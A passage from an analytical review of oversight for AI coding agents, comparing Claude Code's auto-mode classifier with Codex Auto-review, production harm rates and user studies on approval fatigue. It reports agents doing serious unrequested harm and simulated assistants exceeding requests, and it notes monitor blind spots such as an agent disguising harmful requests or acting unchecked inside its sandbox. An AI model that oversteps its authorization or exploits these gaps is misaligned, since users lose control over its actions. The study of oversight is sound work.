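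The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, but it also removes useful evidence, such as the fact that the storage volume at call 143 holds customer records. The classifier might still block the deletion, because the engineer asked the agent to repair a test and never mentioned a volume. Checking whether the user authorized an action can therefore catch some confident mistakes even when nobody has recognized the error.

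After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This brings the user in when the agent is blocked repeatedly, which isn't necessarily when a decision matters most. If the classifier wrongly allows a deletion, for example, the user is never asked to approve it.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The agent works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow actions outside those limits. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer agent approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer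 alternative four times and asked the user three times. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without a check | Read-only tools, edits inside the project and actions under narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules permit |
| What the reviewing model receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
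| What repeated blocks lead to | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | An end to the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Dangerous test actions stopped | 83% of 52 real ones | 90.3% of synthetic ones |
| Ordinary actions stopped | 0.4% of harmless calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The tests differ too much to show which system is safer. Both companies warn that their systems make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

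Both systems choose which actions to review by their possible consequences and by whether the user authorized them, not by value gaps or the agent's entropy. This makes sense for deletions and leaks, but it does not cover the quality of the work. Auto mode runs edits inside the project without a check, and Codex can normally make them inside its sandbox, so neither feature would have stopped the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues studied.

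### Harm in production sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

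These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may come from the work they were doing. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each call by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. But auto mode sessions may run longer, which gives each one more chances to go wrong.

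Restricting the comparison to flagged sessions can also make auto mode look safer than manual mode when it isn't. Suppose that each mode has the same number of sessions and that ten in each involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Anything that causes more harmless auto mode sessions to be flagged would have this effect.

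The production figures agree with the experiment on 1,053 testers. Because the two have different weaknesses, together they make it likely that the classifier prevents more harm than typical users do when they have to approve each request. They don't show that it does better than a careful expert. To compare the classifier with manual approval in real use, Anthropic could randomly assign new users to one or the other and count the harm in all their sessions, flagged or not.

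### Whether asking less often restores attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to judge a fast stream of commands and explanations while pursuing their own goals, so they get into the habit of approving them. As they hand over more of the work, they also get less practice at it and become less able to recognize mistakes. Developers may then train agents on these careless approvals, which would reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve.

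The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper and contains no new experiment. Its evidence for fatigue and loss of skill comes mostly from research on other kinds of automation and on chatbot use, and its claim about the effect on training is a warning about what could happen. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because tired people don't read them closely.

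One response is to have agents ask less often and save people's attention for the decisions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes, as a direction for research, a similar approach in which an action's assessed risk determines whether it needs approval.

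Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this reply. They propose setting clear limits within which an agent may act alone and reviewing related changes in batches. But they combine these measures with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, because asking reviewers less often cannot restore lost skill. It could make the loss worse, since a reviewer who sees only an occasional alarm gets less practice and knows less about what the agent has been doing. Selective escalation might therefore reduce fatigue while worsening the problem Bainbridge called an irony of automation.

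The closest test with people overseeing software agents did not find the expected benefit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went further than the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far.

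| | Participant reviews every action | Model selects ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 18 | 10 |
| Share of requests that went too far | 39% | 70% |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

The model made no selection errors that could have let an excessive action through, and it nearly doubled the share of requests that deserved refusal. Yet participants blocked slightly fewer of the excessive actions. The difference could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that asking people less often made them more careful. They may also have assumed that the model had already removed the worst actions.

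A third group wrote its own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. Participants could let the assistant go ahead, require it to ask first or forbid the action, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, mostly because participants approved excessive actions when asked. Yan assigned some members of this group after the random assignment had ended, so its results are less reliable than the comparison between the other two groups.

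Yan's study is not a fair test of fatigue, though. The session took about 11 minutes, and 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone. Excessive actions were common, so the rare-target effect could have had little influence. Many were also matters of taste, unlike the commands in Anthropic's test, which nobody would want. A participant may have wanted the lounge pass, for example.

The user studies with three simulated robots and with the four-legged robot support selective alerts more strongly. But those operators usually had to help a robot that was stuck or uncertain, which is easier to notice than a plausible command with a hidden consequence. Drivers face a different problem because they may have to react within seconds.

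No published experiment with human reviewers appears to have tested whether selective escalation restores attention over a long session with a software agent. Such an experiment would need sessions of well over 50 requests, with a few errors planted at a realistic rate. One group would review every action, and a second would review only the actions with the highest scores. A third would review as many actions as the second, chosen at random except for the planted errors, which all three groups would see. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether fewer requests make people more attentive, and comparing the second and third would show whether a better selection does.
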